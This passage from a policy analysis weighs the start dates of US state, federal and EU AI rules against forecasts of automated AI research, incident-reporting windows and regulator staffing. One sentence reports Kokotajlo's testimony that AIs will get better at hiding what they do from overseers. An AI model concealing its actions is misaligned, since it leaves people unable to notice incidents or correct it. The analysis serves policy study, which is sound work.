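| March 2028 | – | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher |
| June 2028 | Most SAFE AI Act measures, if it became law in December 2026 | – |
| August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI in products | – |
| End of 2028 | – | Automated AI research: Kokotajlo about 50%, Clark about 60% |
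| 2030 | – | Superintelligence in Plan A's default case |
| 2040 | – | Superintelligence if Plan A works |

Clark gives a 30% chance that a company will automate its AI research by the end of 2027. If this happened at the end of that year, the three state laws would be in force, but Illinois's audits would not have begun. The SAFE AI Act would still be about six months from full operation even if it had become law in December 2026. The EU's duties for most high-risk systems would have been in effect for a few weeks, but they were written with uses such as hiring in mind and would do little about an AI designing its successor.

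The state laws would mostly produce information, which might come slowly compared with the research. If automated research went ten times as fast as today's, a company could make about a month's progress in the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting an incident, and five months' progress in the 15 days that California allows. Someone also has to notice the incident, which Kokotajlo told senators will get harder as AIs become better at hiding what they do.

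The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover. But a company can use a model for research without selling it, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such internal work. That argument may soon be tested, because the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit. These staff would have to keep up with several companies at once.

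If automation came at the end of 2028 instead, Illinois's audits would have started and all the EU's postponed duties would apply. The SAFE AI Act would be fully working only if it became law by the end of June 2027. To be ready for OpenAI's target of March 2028, it would have had to become law in September 2026. Automation in 2030 would leave time for all of these rules, and probably for others not yet drafted.

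### Rushed rules and late ones

A forecast with probabilities could help lawmakers decide how soon a law should take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened at the end of June 2027, Clark's forecast implies a 60% chance of fully automated AI research before those measures started. If Congress cut the delay to six months, the measures would start at the end of 2027 and the chance would be 30%. On a forecast as broad as Ord's, which puts only about 10% on transformative AI by 2029, the same change would reduce the risk of the measures starting too late by a few percentage points at most. Lawmakers who trust Ord's forecast might prefer to spend the extra year writing better rules.

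The EU's experience shows the risk of setting legal dates before the necessary standards are ready. Without standards, companies would not have known how to meet their duties, and regulators would have had trouble judging compliance. Postponement avoided this, but it also showed companies that a deadline may move if preparation is late. If opponents of the delay are right about who held up the standards, the delay rewarded the companies responsible.

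A 16-month delay seems defensible for rules on hiring software, although it will harm applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. Delay looks considerably worse for powers over the most capable AI, because a legislature can fix a clumsy reporting rule the following year but may be unable to recover lost control. The readiness rule would then call for an early percentile. That is a reason to start hiring evaluators and building tests now, but a weaker reason to impose strict limits immediately.

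Some provisions would depend on what an AI can do rather than on a date. All three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but a company could avoid this by keeping the model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better able to see such a model because they would work inside the company. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic also proposed requiring developers to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

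The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Regulators can check that number more easily than they can measure dangerous abilities, but it will become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as companies learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

Even a rule triggered by a model's capabilities needs a start date. If the power to block a model takes effect 18 months after a bill passes, regulators can't use it in time to stop a model that becomes dangerous after 12 months. Congress could set different start dates for different parts of a bill, so that evaluators enter the companies within a few months and the rules that need more drafting take effect later.
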